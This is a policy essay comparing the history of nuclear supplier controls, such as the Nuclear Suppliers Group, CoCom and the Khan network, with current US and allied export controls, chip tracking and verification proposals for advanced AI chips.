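In December 2025 Nvidia announced software that tracks the location of its data-centre chips but has no "kill switch" to turn them off remotely, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s Latest Software Service Tracks GPU Location* (2025). Customers could choose whether to install it. The product, Fleet Intelligence, collects data on the servers and uses communication delays to assess where they are, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026).

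On November 30, 2026, Nvidia said it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use the software, which can supply evidence for BIS audits. According to Voltgrid News, Nvidia did not say when the requirement would start, which chips it would cover or what would happen to customers that refuse.

Fleet Intelligence covered more than 100,000 chips at that point. That is a substantial trial but a small share of the world's AI chips, since OpenAI alone had access to the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025. The software can monitor the Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200, but its signed identity check works only on the newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, according to Converge Digest's *NVIDIA's New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform*. This makes the owner's report easier to fake for older chips. The 100,000 chips belong to customers who agreed to the monitoring,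 so the trial shows that the software runs at scale but gives little evidence of how well it would work against a smuggler.

### Registries and licences inside the chip

Knowing a chip's location is more useful if regulators also know where it is supposed to be. A chip registry would record each chip's serial number, owner and site from the factory until its destruction, much as the IAEA's accounts do for nuclear material. IAPS compares this to the identification numbers of mobile phones, which networks can check against a list of stolen handsets. Chips are easier to register than most goods because few factories make them. Ansari cites a 2023 count of fewer than two dozen plants that make advanced chips.

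A registry alone would have the weakness that Iraq exposed, because it contains only what people report. Location checks can test some of its entries. For instance, if 5,000 registered chips in Johor stop responding in the same week, investigators know which owner to visit.

Hardware licences would go further by making it possible to disable a chip. The chip would run only while it held a digital permission, signed by an authority and valid for a limited time or amount of computation. In one scheme that Ansari describes, a chip with an expired licence would drop to 1 percent of its performance. A smuggled chip would lose most of its value when its licence expired, even if nobody knew where it was.

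Another design would spread thousands of small security blocks across the chip. Each would check the licence and control some essential part of the circuit. A block would need about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would need 400 million, or 0.5 percent of the H100's 80 billion. Ansari suspects that the blocks would have to be larger to resist attackers who measure a chip's power use or disturb its voltage to make a check fail.

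Nobody has built a working prototype of such a system for AI chips. Ansari cites an estimate that development would take 18 months to four years, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to be in use. A system begun at the end of 2026 would therefore become useful between mid-2032 and the end of 2034, and the millions of chips already sold would never have the feature.

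Ansari sorts the mechanisms by how close they are to use. "Near term" means that they need engineering work but no fundamental research.

| Mechanism | What it could do | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection of data centres | Confirm which chips are at a site | Possible now |
| Location checks by software | Show roughly where a chip is | Near term |
| Chip registry | Record who should have each chip | Near term |
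| Meter on the chip | Count how much computation it has done | Needs research |
| Licence or off-switch in the chip | Stop unauthorised use | Needs research |
| Joint approval by several governments | Prevent a training run from starting without consent | Speculative |

The study concludes that the tools an international treaty would need most are also the least mature. Export controls can work with less information, because just knowing that a chip isn't in China is useful. Verifying compliance with a treaty that limited training would require knowing what the chips were doing.

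Cloud companies can partly answer that question from their own records. When nobody was trying to hide the work, software has recognised AI training with 95 percent accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic. But researchers haven't systematically tested it against customers who disguise their work. A customer could also divide the job among providers. Training the language model BLOOM took about 5.8 × 10²³ operations, and in theory a developer could present that as 58 separate jobs of 10²² each.

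### Security, privacy and lost sales

Nvidia has objected to anything that might weaken its products' security, with the slogan "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which defends a bill to require location checks, replies that the bill rules these out. The bill's text bars anyone from reading it as requiring mechanisms that could hinder a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". That answers the objection to this bill, but buyers may still worry about later bills, with some reason, because IAPS itself mentions that regulators might one day lock or slow down chips in restricted places.

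The threat to privacy depends on the mechanism. A location accurate to 60 miles reveals little about a company's work, and the owner has already given the seller a delivery address. Records of how customers use their chips could expose commercial secrets. Ansari sees a basic tension between proof and privacy, because stronger proof generally requires more disclosure.

A remote off-switch would threaten the sovereignty of countries that import chips. The IAEA works with the consent of the states it inspects and can't shut down their reactors remotely. A licence inside the chip would let whoever signs the permissions, most likely the United States, shut the chip down from abroad. Some designers propose that several governments would have to agree before anyone could withhold permission, but Ansari found no detailed plan for this.

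The commercial objection to tracking is that it would drive buyers away. DQIndia's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* accepts that companies may have good reasons to verify locations but argues that a government mandate would make American technology look like a tool of the US government. Chinese regulators had already questioned the H20's security without any such mandate. IAPS expects the opposite effect on trade, since a government that can check where chips are has less need to restrict sales to whole countries. One reseller's reaction to Nvidia's requirement supports both sides. Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, which serves customers in Malaysia, told Martin that the new compliance measures were "another hurdle", but that his company would gladly adopt the software if it helped customers get approval. The effect on sales probably depends on whether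 verified buyers get faster licences, which BIS hasn't so far promised.

Companies also disagree about whether a mandate is feasible. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the proposed tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had privately responded, "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia didn't respond to a request for comment. Less than three weeks later, it decided to require Fleet Intelligence, which makes it hard to argue that basic location tracking is infeasible.

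### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the original bill would require advanced chips to have security mechanisms before export and would require exporters to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering.

The US House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (July 2025), a revised text, would let companies check chips' locations through a landmark server or carry out periodic audits and inventories at the buyer's site, which would suit data centres that stay offline. An American company that keeps continuous, secure control of its chips could instead certify periodically that none are missing. The Commerce Secretary could also accept other methods.

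These options differ considerably in strength. A signed reply from a chip is hard for the owner to fake, while an audit is only as reliable as the auditor. A certification is more like an end-use statement that the company renews periodically, although American prosecutors can easily pursue an American company that lies in one. The strength of the checks would therefore depend largely on which methods the Commerce Department accepts from which companies.

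By July 2026 lawmakers were trying to add the bill and two other chip measures to the annual defence bill. China's government denounced the measures as a threat to global supply chains (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). On December 3 Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval the plan needed, agreed to include all three (Faisal 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*).

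House Republicans released the defence bill on December 8. It contains new requirements for businesses to track their chips, and the House could vote on it that week, according to *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026). The requirements were not yet law, since both chambers still had to pass the bill and the president had to sign it.

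## Why suppliers agree to hold back, and when they do not

A government that refuses a dangerous sale loses the income, but it gains security only if other suppliers refuse too. Suppliers therefore face a collective-action problem, because all would be better off if all held back, yet each has a reason to sell.

### Two suppliers and one buyer

Suppose countries A and B can each supply an enrichment plant to a buyer whose intentions worry them both. The sale would bring a profit of 4, in any unit. If both offer to sell, they split the profit and get 2 each. Once the buyer has a plant, the danger lowers each supplier's result by 3, whoever sold it. In the table, A's result comes first.

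| | B refuses | B sells |
|---|---|---|
| **A refuses** | 0, 0 | −3, 1 |
| **A sells** | 1, −3 | −1, −1 |

If B refuses, A gets 1 by selling and 0 by refusing. If B sells, A loses 1 by selling and 3 by refusing. A therefore does better by selling whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both sell and each loses 1, although each would have got 0 if both had refused. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

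A greater danger changes the choice. If the plant does each supplier 5 units of harm instead of 3, A would lose 1 as the only seller, so it prefers to refuse as long as B refuses. If B sells, A still prefers to sell, because the plant will harm it either way and selling earns it half the profit. Each supplier now mainly needs to know what the other will do, and common control lists and denial notices help with that.

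Repeated dealings help too. Suppose A and B face the original choice every year, and one sale by either ends their restraint for good. A supplier that breaks the agreement gains 1 this year and loses 1 every year afterwards, so it does better to hold back if it values each year more than half as much as the year before. This only works if the suppliers notice each other's sales.

A powerful third country can also change the payoffs. If it imposes a penalty of 3 on any seller, A gets −2 instead of 1 by selling alone, and −4 instead of −1 by selling alongside B. A then does better by refusing, whatever B does. Paying A 3 to refuse has the same effect.

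The table assumes that A and B see the same danger. If B sees none, it gains 4 by selling alone, and appeals to common security won't persuade it to hold back. Only the penalty or the payment might persuade it, and a penalty of 3 would be too small.

### Buyers, suppliers and great powers

Gheorghe bases a theory of nuclear trade on competition among suppliers in *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* (2019). A buyer with several possible suppliers can play them off against one another to get a lower price, a better product and weaker conditions on use. India did this in the 1950s. Homi Bhabha, head of its nuclear programme, accepted an invitation to Moscow in 1955 while the United States was arranging to supply a reactor. Indian officials then told the Americans what the Soviet Union could offer. India also bargained with Britain, Canada and France, and resisted international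 inspection of what it bought.

The great powers are "thwarters" in this theory. They want to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, so they try to organise the suppliers into a cartel with common rules. Gheorghe expects them to succeed most easily when there is only one great power and least easily when there are several bitter rivals, and the record from 1945 to 2014 fits this prediction.

| Period | Great powers | Expected spread | New nuclear states |
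|---|---|---|---|
| 1945–74 | Two, in intense rivalry | Steep growth | 7 |
| 1975–90 | Two, in milder rivalry | Slower growth | 2 |
| 1991–2014 | One | No net growth | 1 gained, 1 lost |

In the last period, North Korea acquired nuclear weapons and South Africa gave its weapons up. Three periods are too few to rule out other explanations. For example, the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970, and the countries with the strongest motives and industries may have built their bombs first. Gheorghe also identified the suppliers of 774 research reactors, 671 power reactors and 254 enrichment and reprocessing plants, and found that sales of the most sensitive plants fell after 1975. But the count includes only whole facilities, and much of what Pakistan and Iraq bought was components.

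Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman offered a different account in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015). In their game-theoretic model, the treaty system has to be both a bargain, in which most countries give up the bomb in return for benefits, and a cartel that the superpowers impose. Some scholars see it as only one or the other. The superpowers can jointly coerce a few holdouts, but only if most countries comply willingly. The two rivals cooperate because each has learned that an ally with its own bomb is harder to control.

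Coe and Vaynman point to France's conduct in NATO and China's break with the Soviet Union. In a 2017 review forum on ISSF, a site that reviews security scholarship, the historian Leopoldo Nuti replied that this neglects the wider setting. He gave more weight to Soviet fears of a West German bomb and to the nuclear parity that left each superpower vulnerable to the other.

Both theories are consistent with superpower cooperation from the mid-1970s, but they differ over the likely obstacle to supplier restraint. In Gheorghe's theory, the obstacle is rivalry between the great powers, whereas in Coe and Vaynman's, the superpowers may be on the same side against a reluctant ally.

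### The London meetings and France's refusal

India exploded a nuclear device in May 1974, using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied without safeguards. About ten weeks later, Henry Kissinger, the US Secretary of State, talked with his policy staff about a meeting of nuclear suppliers. The United States invited Britain, the Soviet Union, West Germany, France, Canada and Japan, and the seven countries began meeting in London in 1975.

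The seven supplier governments quickly agreed on a list of nuclear goods and most of the conditions for selling them, but not on whether to require full-scope safeguards. *Finally a functional regime* (Stewart, 2025) uses British archives to trace this disagreement. Before the September 1975 meeting, British officials believed that four of the seven governments supported the requirement and two more would accept it if France did. France refused because it had stayed out of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which it considered discriminatory, and did not want its export policy to depend on whether other countries had joined.

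France did accept common rules to keep suppliers from competing by weakening their conditions. These rules suited its own exporters, who could otherwise lose orders to a laxer rival. To get around the larger disagreement, British officials suggested that any plant through which inspected material passed should itself be inspected, so that safeguards would gradually spread through a buyer's industry. The Americans doubted that France would like this any better. In November 1975 France accepted the guidelines without full-scope safeguards.

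Meanwhile, the United States pressed suppliers to stop individual sales. South Korea wanted a reprocessing plant from France and reactors from Canada. France agreed to withdraw its offer if somebody compensated it for the lost contract. Canada threatened to withhold its reactors, and the United States threatened to stop financing the reactors it had already sold to South Korea. South Korea began to back down in January 1976. Gheorghe treats this as a success for the new cartel, but the methods were payments and threats outside the group's common rules, much like the payment and penalty in the two-supplier example.

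After Jimmy Carter became president in January 1977, the United States concentrated on stopping reprocessing and set up a separate international study of the fuel cycle. Joseph Nye, the official responsible for non-proliferation, later told Stewart that this had kicked the question of full-scope safeguards "into the long grass". Britain, West Germany and the Soviet Union wanted the suppliers to keep meeting. France objected that developing countries would think the suppliers were ganging up on them. The group met in September 1977, agreed to publish its guidelines, and did not hold another full meeting until 1991.

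The main obstacle was therefore an American ally, which Coe and Vaynman's account allows for, and the Soviet Union was on Washington's side. *A More Geopoliticized Nuclear Suppliers Group* (Hibbs 2017) describes how the superpowers also worked together to pursue a West German exporter that was sending Soviet heavy water to Pakistan and India under false declarations. Moscow also cracked down on officials in Ukraine who were shipping heavy water in amounts just under the 1,000-kilogram threshold for controls.

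Rivalry still hindered cooperation. When Britain discovered that Pakistan was seeking inverters for centrifuges, it asked other governments one by one to stop the sales, and British officials were wary of telling Moscow because they feared it would exploit the matter politically. Stewart thinks regular meetings would probably have produced common controls on dual-use goods much sooner.

The long gap also weakens Gheorghe's description of the group as a highly effective cartel from 1975. Its published guidelines still applied, and American pressure stopped some large sales, but the governments had no regular forum for closing loopholes or telling each other which exports they had refused. In 1978 a French company sold Romania a laboratory with shielded chambers for handling spent fuel, after offering a lower price and less intrusive inspections than its American competitor. Romanian scientists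 used the chambers to extract plutonium in 1985.

### Completion after Iraq

The discovery of Iraq's secret weapons programme brought the suppliers back together. They met in The Hague in March 1991, and a working group drew up the dual-use controls in four meetings over nine months. In the spring of 1992 the full group adopted those controls and the full-scope safeguards rule. It also agreed to meet regularly and adopted a procedure for reporting refusals.

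In March 1991 France told other governments that it was now ready to accept full-scope safeguards, and it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in August 1992. By then the United States, Germany and several other members already required full-scope safeguards under their own policies, so a common rule required little change from them and stopped competitors from undercutting them. The rule also did not restrict sales between members, since all of them would be in the treaty.

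Gheorghe attributes the stronger rules to the United States' position as the only remaining great power. Stewart gives more weight to Iraq and to France's change of policy. These explanations overlap, because the end of the Cold War also gave France less reason to stand apart from the treaty. The stronger rules came about 17 years after the first meetings, which shows how long one important supplier can hold up a group that decides by consensus.

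Romania shows why the effect of the new rules is hard to measure. It gave up its weapons ambitions soon after the Cold War, when foreign suppliers would no longer sell it what it needed. But Romanians had also overthrown Nicolae Ceaușescu, the ruler who wanted the weapons option, in December 1989, and either change might have been enough to end those ambitions.

### Exceptions for India and Pakistan

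The full-scope safeguards rule soon conflicted with sales that powerful members wanted to make. Russia planned to build power reactors in India, which did not have full-scope safeguards. Russia said the sale was exempt because its 1988 agreement with India predated the rule. The United States asked for evidence of a commercial contract from that time, but Russia did not provide it and went ahead with the sale.

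In 2001 Russia also sent India reactor fuel, citing the exception for supplies essential to safe operation. According to Hibbs, virtually all the other governments thought the shipment broke the guidelines. Russia suspended deliveries in 2004 but resumed them in 2006 with little opposition, because by then the United States wanted to trade with India too.

The United States announced in 2005 that it would negotiate a nuclear agreement with India. It first considered asking the group to lift the full-scope safeguards requirement for India if India met specific criteria. But the United States, France and Russia, which all hoped to sell reactors, then insisted on a one-off exception without criteria. The United States put diplomatic pressure on several governments that had reservations, and the group granted the exemption by consensus in September 2008.

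China had sold Pakistan two power reactors before joining the NSG in 2004. In 2010 it told the group that it would supply two more at the same site, Chashma, and said an earlier agreement covered them. The United States disputed this. Like Russia before it, China offered no proof of an earlier contract, and it later expanded its sales to another site, at Karachi.

The suppliers still showed some restraint in these cases. The reactors were power plants under IAEA inspection, and the governments did not make similar exceptions for enrichment plants. But the exceptions served the interests of great powers with goods to sell, and the other members had no means of punishing them. In the repeated version of the two-supplier game, suppliers hold back because they expect a violation to hurt them later.

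The consensus rule also made membership a contest between the great powers. The United States has supported India's entry since 2011, while China has opposed it, eventually insisting that India first join the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a state without nuclear weapons. In 2016 a former chairman of the group, Rafael Grossi, got India to agree in principle not to block Pakistan if India joined first, but China still refused to let India in.

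Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the NSG has included governments that sanction one another. The United States and the European Union ban most dual-use exports to Russia but need its consent to change the group's lists. Reitmann found that members now share less information. They still agreed on list changes in 2023 and 2025 and completed their review of enrichment technology in 2024. These decisions were technical or left existing rules in place, so they are weak evidence that the group could still agree on something as costly as the 1992 rule.

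Gheorghe expects rivalry between the United States, China and Russia to weaken the group and let more countries obtain weapons technology. In January 2026 the Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* gave a similar warning about the wider non-proliferation system, but argued that the three powers still share an interest in cooperating.

### CoCom's veto and the Wassenaar Arrangement

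The United States had an older model for restricting sales to a rival. In 1949 it and its European allies created the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, to limit what they sold to the Soviet bloc. Japan joined later, and by the end the committee had 17 members. It kept common lists of weapons, nuclear goods and industrial technology, and any member could generally veto another's sale of a listed item to the bloc.

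French officials said in 1975 that they did not want a committee like CoCom for nuclear goods. Gheorghe writes that a sale does not take place if even one cartel member opposes it. That describes CoCom much better than the NSG, whose members consult about a sale that another member has refused but can still approve it.

The allies accepted the veto because they faced a common military opponent and relied on American protection. They also risked losing American aid, since a 1951 US law allowed Washington to cut it off for countries that sent strategic goods to the Soviet bloc. But governments could veto only the sales they knew about. In the early 1980s, the Japanese company Toshiba Machine used false export papers to sell the Soviet Union machines for making quieter submarine propellers.

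CoCom lost its purpose when the Soviet bloc collapsed, and its members dissolved it in March 1994. In 1996 they and other states, including Russia, established the Wassenaar Arrangement for conventional arms and dual-use goods. Its members agree on common control lists, but each government decides on its own exports, and no member can veto another's sales.

The United States could not use the Wassenaar Arrangement to restrict chip sales to China. According to CSIS, adding an item to the control list requires the consent of every member, including Russia, and can take up to three years even under good conditions. Even if Russia consented, a rule aimed at China would contradict the founding document, which says the arrangement "will not be directed against any state or group of states".

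Some members have avoided Russia's veto by adopting matching national controls on items the full group could not approve, an approach known as "Wassenaar minus one". But each government still has to find the authority in its own law and decide that the danger justifies the lost sales.

### How American rules reach foreign factories

The United States imposed its chip controls in October 2022 without waiting for its allies, so a Chinese factory cut off from American machines could still buy Dutch and Japanese ones. One American official admitted at the time that the controls would "lose effectiveness over time if other countries don't join us".

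Washington's main legal tool for reaching those suppliers is the foreign direct product rule, which extends American export controls to goods made abroad with American technology. The 25 percent rule for re-exports is instead based on how much American content a foreign article contains. A chip made in Taiwan with no American parts can still come under the foreign direct product rule because the factory used American machines or software.

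An exporter has to look at both how a product was made and where it is going. If a Taiwanese factory uses American equipment to make an advanced AI chip for a customer in China, the chip needs an American licence even though it never enters the United States. The factory has a strong reason to comply, because BIS could cut off the machines, software and spare parts the factory needs to keep running.

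BIS widened the rule in December 2024. Foreign-made chipmaking equipment could now come under American controls if it contained any amount of American-origin chips, and a chip counted as American if it was made with American machines. CSIS concludes that the rule effectively treated every chip in the world as American. A Korean machine with one ordinary control chip could therefore need an American licence to go to certain Chinese factories.

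BIS exempted Japan and the Netherlands, which had controls of their own, but not South Korea. Korean companies faced restrictions on both chipmaking equipment and high-bandwidth memory, but might be exempted if their government adopted equivalent rules. The United States was using these penalties and exemptions to push other governments to adopt similar controls.

### What the allies adopted

The Netherlands and Japan moved first, after a reported deal with Washington. In June 2023 the Dutch government introduced a licence requirement for advanced chipmaking machines, including some of ASML's deep ultraviolet models, which are a generation older than its extreme ultraviolet machines. The government used a provision of EU law that lets member states control unlisted goods for reasons of public security. Japan required licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment under a 1949 foreign trade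 law.

Both governments therefore had the necessary powers before Washington asked. CSIS concludes that missing legal authority can't fully explain why allies were slower and less strict than the United States. The allies' tools are narrower, though, and no ally has a real equivalent of the foreign direct product rule.

| Government | Main measures | Important limits |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | Licences for advanced chipmaking machines since 2023, tightened several times | No list of restricted foreign buyers under export control law |
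| Japan | Licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment since July 2023 | Its list of restricted buyers covers only weapons of mass destruction and certain military uses |
| South Korea | Case-by-case limits on transfers of valuable industrial technology | The law aims mainly to protect Korean companies' competitiveness |
| Taiwan | Limits on companies and citizens who help China's chip industry, and licences for sales to Huawei since 2025 | Many of the measures lie outside its export control system |

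Taiwan went further than the others in June 2025, when it put Huawei and SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, on its list of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive controlled goods. A few months earlier, CSIS had found no ally that publicly restricted Chinese chip companies the way the United States did.

The Dutch and Japanese rules left other gaps. Kevin Wolf, a former American export control official, told the Senate in February 2023 that the deal would not stop Dutch and Japanese citizens from supporting advanced chip factories in China. American citizens already needed a licence for such work. The deal also lacked special controls on goods for making chipmaking equipment in China. Japan did not adopt a presumption of denial, so its officials could approve sales that BIS would normally refuse.

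A company can also avoid a purely national rule by moving production. When Japan tightened licensing for certain chipmaking chemicals going to South Korea in 2019, Japanese companies made them at Korean subsidiaries instead. A rule like the foreign direct product rule would have let Japan control what those factories made with its technology.

The negotiations also gave buyers time to stock up on the machines that the Dutch and Japanese governments meant to restrict. The two governments announced their plans in March 2023, but Japan's rules took effect in July and the Dutch rules in September. Chinese imports of chipmaking equipment rose from $2.9 billion in June and July 2022 to $5 billion in the same months of 2023, and most came from the Netherlands and Japan.

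### China's counter-controls

China has tried to deter suppliers from refusing to sell. Its ambassador to the Netherlands, Tan Jian, warned that China "won't just swallow this" as the Dutch moved towards the American position. China has also expanded its own export controls. Its 2020 export control law lets officials restrict unlisted goods whose use could harm China's security or interests, and regulations issued in October 2024 added a counterpart to the American list of restricted buyers.

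In July 2023, days after the Dutch government published its new rules, China announced licence requirements for gallium and germanium. Manufacturers use these metals in specialised chips, optical fibre and infrared equipment, and China produces nearly all the world's newly refined gallium. In December 2024, China banned sales of both metals to the United States, one day after BIS expanded the chip controls.

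China's licence requirements for rare earths and magnets had a wider effect. China introduced them in April 2025, during a dispute over American tariffs, and applied them to buyers everywhere. Some carmakers in Europe and Japan ran short of parts and had to halt production. In October China announced that even foreign-made goods could need a Chinese licence if certain Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 percent of their value. This resembled the American rules on foreign goods, whose usual threshold is 25 percent.

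The following month China suspended the October measures for a year as part of a truce with the United States. In return, the United States suspended a rule that had extended its restrictions to companies at least half owned by a listed firm. China therefore won a relaxation of American controls by threatening to withhold its own exports.

This means suppliers may be penalized for refusing to sell, as well as for selling. The Netherlands already risks losing access to American technology if ASML sells to China, and now Dutch manufacturers may lose access to Chinese minerals if ASML refuses. The nuclear suppliers of the 1970s worried about complaints from disappointed buyers, but few of those buyers could shut down a supplier's car factories.

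### Bringing the allies into line, 2025–26

The United States and its allies tried several forms of coordination in 2025 and 2026. In 2025 the European Union added quantum computers and some chipmaking equipment to its common control list, although members of the Wassenaar Arrangement had not been able to agree to control them. That December the US State Department launched Pax Silica, a non-binding declaration on secure supply chains for AI. Japan and South Korea signed it, but it did not commit them to match American chip controls.

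Washington also tightened its control over Korean companies. Samsung and SK Hynix own large memory factories in China and depend on American equipment to run them. In August 2025 BIS withdrew the open-ended permission that had let them bring in that equipment, and later replaced it with annual approvals for 2026. Approving the equipment yearly gives the United States regular leverage over the companies, and indirectly over their government.

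A bill in Congress, the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act, would go much further. It would give allies with large chip industries 150 days to bring their controls on China into line with Washington's. If they didn't, the Commerce Department would have to apply American restrictions to their equipment makers, according to *Roundup* (2026) from Xinhua, China's state news agency. The bill covers servicing as well as sales. Chipmaking machines need regular maintenance, so a servicing ban could reduce the output of machines that China already owns.

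The Netherlands would be among the countries hardest hit by the MATCH Act. ASML earns about a fifth of its net revenue in China, and IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reports that up to $9 billion in sales is at risk. In November the Dutch government called the bill's reach unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*, 2026). Later that month the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that the Netherlands "will not have its policies dictated to it".

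Stan (2026), in *Dutch minister says US chip curbs bill puts Europe at a disadvantage*, describes the Dutch objection to the bill as a sharp change for a government that had usually yielded to American pressure. In 2023 it had criticised American restrictions and then adopted its own. Dutch minister Sjoerdsma said that if Congress passed the bill, the Netherlands would ask the administration not to enforce it.

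Supporters in Congress wanted to attach the bill to the annual defence bill. But on December 8, 2026, IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reported that Senator Ruben Gallego thought the bill was too broad and might be delayed until the following year. Gallego still expected enough political support for further restrictions on China. Sjoerdsma was due in Washington that week to argue against the bill, and the EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, had said that allies should agree on export controls through consultation.

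### Agreement by consent and agreement by pressure

The NSG has relied on inducements and pressure as well as consent. Washington arranged compensation for France, threatened South Korea, and pressed reluctant governments to accept the exemption for India. But members could refuse a new common rule, and France did so for years. By contrast, the foreign direct product rule lets Washington apply American controls to ASML even if the Dutch government refuses to adopt them.

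Pressure gets suppliers to agree faster than negotiation alone. The Netherlands and Japan had rules in force within a year of the first American chip controls, whereas the nuclear suppliers took about 17 years to adopt full-scope safeguards. Speed matters more for chips than for nuclear technology, because companies release better chips every year or two and buyers can stockpile chipmaking machines while governments negotiate.

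However, pressure is less effective at getting help with enforcement. Dutch licensing officers can question ASML and Dutch customs can stop a shipment at the port, but American officials can't do either without the Dutch government's cooperation. A government that feels the rule was imposed on it may interpret it narrowly, approve borderline sales or assign few investigators to it. The nuclear suppliers also depend on national enforcement, but nearly all of them want to prevent new nuclear states, so they have their own reason to look for violations.

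American pressure also depends on foreign companies' need for American technology. Each expansion of the rule gives them a reason to replace American parts and software. This would be slow and costly for a company like ASML, whose machines contain thousands of specialised components, so American leverage is probably strong for now. It is likely to be weakest with makers of simpler equipment, who can find other suppliers more easily.

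Controls that rely on consent can also weaken when members' interests change. Russia and China stayed in the NSG while making sales that other members considered violations, and the group could do little about it. A penalty imposed by one powerful country might have deterred a smaller supplier from making such sales. Penalizing Russia or China would have been much harder, and no country was in a position to penalize the United States when it sought an exception for India.

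In the chip case, the allies disagree about the danger. The American government sees advanced computing in China as a threat to its military position. The Dutch government accepts some security controls but also weighs ASML's revenue, its own right to decide, and possible Chinese retaliation. In the two-supplier game, sharing more information about sales would not resolve that disagreement. Washington would have to persuade the Dutch that the danger is greater than they think, compensate them for lost business, or keep the penalty in place.

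BIS has also tried rewarding countries that match its controls. In September 2024 it restricted quantum computers and some advanced chipmaking technology, but let exporters ship them without individual licences to countries that had adopted equivalent rules. Japan and Britain were among the first to qualify. Both had already decided to control these items, so their participation doesn't show that easier trade would persuade a government to give up sales as valuable as ASML's.

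## How barred buyers obtain restricted goods

Even if every supplier refuses to sell to a barred buyer, the goods may still reach it through diversion. A Malaysian company would be diverting chips if it bought 5,000 H100s for a data centre in Johor and then shipped them to Shenzhen. Prosecutors also call it diversion when the first sale went ahead without a licence because someone lied about the destination.

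A barred buyer also has options that may be legal. It can order goods that fall just below a threshold or that nobody thought to list. It can buy from a supplier that hasn't joined the agreement. If it wants computing power, it can rent time on chips abroad instead of importing them.

| Route | Nuclear example | Chip example |
|---|---|---|
| Diversion | American pressure sensors that reached Iran through China | Servers that prosecutors say a Southeast Asian company shipped on to China |
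| Unlisted goods | Pakistan's inverters in the 1970s | Nvidia's H20 before April 2025 |
| Supplier outside the agreement | A. Q. Khan's centrifuge network | Dutch and Japanese chipmaking machines until mid-2023 |
| Use abroad | No close equivalent | Chips rented in a foreign data centre |

Customs officers can catch diverted goods, but governments can stop a legal sale only by lengthening the control list, bringing more suppliers into the agreement or regulating who may use the goods abroad.

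### Pakistan's inverters

Khan returned to Pakistan in 1975 and used his contacts among Urenco's suppliers to buy parts in Europe. The supplier countries' control list at the time covered only items made specially for nuclear use, so Pakistan mainly bought dual-use goods, which British officials called "grey area" items, according to Stewart.

As early as 1976, British officials knew that Pakistan might be trying to buy inverters for an enrichment programme. The orders were useful intelligence because they showed that Pakistan planned to use centrifuges. But exporting the inverters was legal. Britain could control its own sales, persuade a few other governments to do the same, or seek a common rule for all dual-use goods. The NSG had no such rule, and its members stopped meeting after September 1977.

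The Department of Trade was reluctant to act because it feared harming exports unrelated to bombs. In October 1978, after a meeting with the manufacturer Emersons, a department official accepted a licence requirement as "the only practicable way of preventing this export". The official still doubted that it would work, and assumed that Britain would refuse licences only for inverters that could run centrifuges and were likely to be used for that.

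Britain then approached the governments of five countries where it believed companies made suitable inverters (the United States, West Germany, the Netherlands, France and Switzerland) and six where it believed they might (Canada, Japan, Australia, Austria, Sweden and Italy). It didn't approach other countries that it thought could make them if they wished, including the Soviet Union, China, India, South Korea and Brazil. Pakistan would therefore still have had possible suppliers even if all eleven governments had agreed.

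Stewart dates Pakistan's first working centrifuges to 1978, the year Britain decided to require licences. The control therefore came too late to stop the first machines, though it could still make a larger plant harder to build. American diplomats were also trying to slow Pakistan's programme, but they focused on reprocessing while Pakistan was pursuing enrichment.

In the Zangger Committee in 1981, Britain proposed common controls on centrifuge components. The committee could only interpret the treaty's phrase "especially designed or prepared", so it could do little to control general-purpose inverters. Some governments adopted their own dual-use controls during the 1980s, so what a buyer could get depended on which country it tried to buy from.

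### The Khan network as a supplier

Khan later sold the kinds of goods he had learned to buy. In a discussion at the think tank Carnegie, David Albright, who wrote a book on Khan's network, described sales or offers to four countries. Wood and colleagues also report an offer to Iraq, which Iraq turned down.

| Country | What the network offered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Iran | 2,000 first-generation centrifuges, in 1987 | Iran bought only a few |
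| Iraq | Centrifuge parts and designs | Iraq declined because it feared a sting operation |
| South Africa | Centrifuge designs, in 1989 | The government thought the price was too high |
| Libya | A plant with 6,000 centrifuges, a factory to make more, and a weapon design | Libya bought them in the 1990s and later gave up its programme |
| North Korea | Centrifuges, parts and designs | North Korea received them |

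Pakistan was outside the NSG, so Khan could offer equipment that the group's members had agreed to withhold. But the network also depended on companies inside member countries. Albright said most of the firms that contributed parts or designs did so unwittingly, because Khan manipulated them. These firms took the orders for ordinary industrial sales.

The network's customers could buy a whole package, whereas Pakistan had shopped for hundreds of separate parts. They therefore placed fewer orders that might be refused or alert an intelligence agency. Iran ran its secret programme for more than 15 years before outsiders exposed it in 2002.

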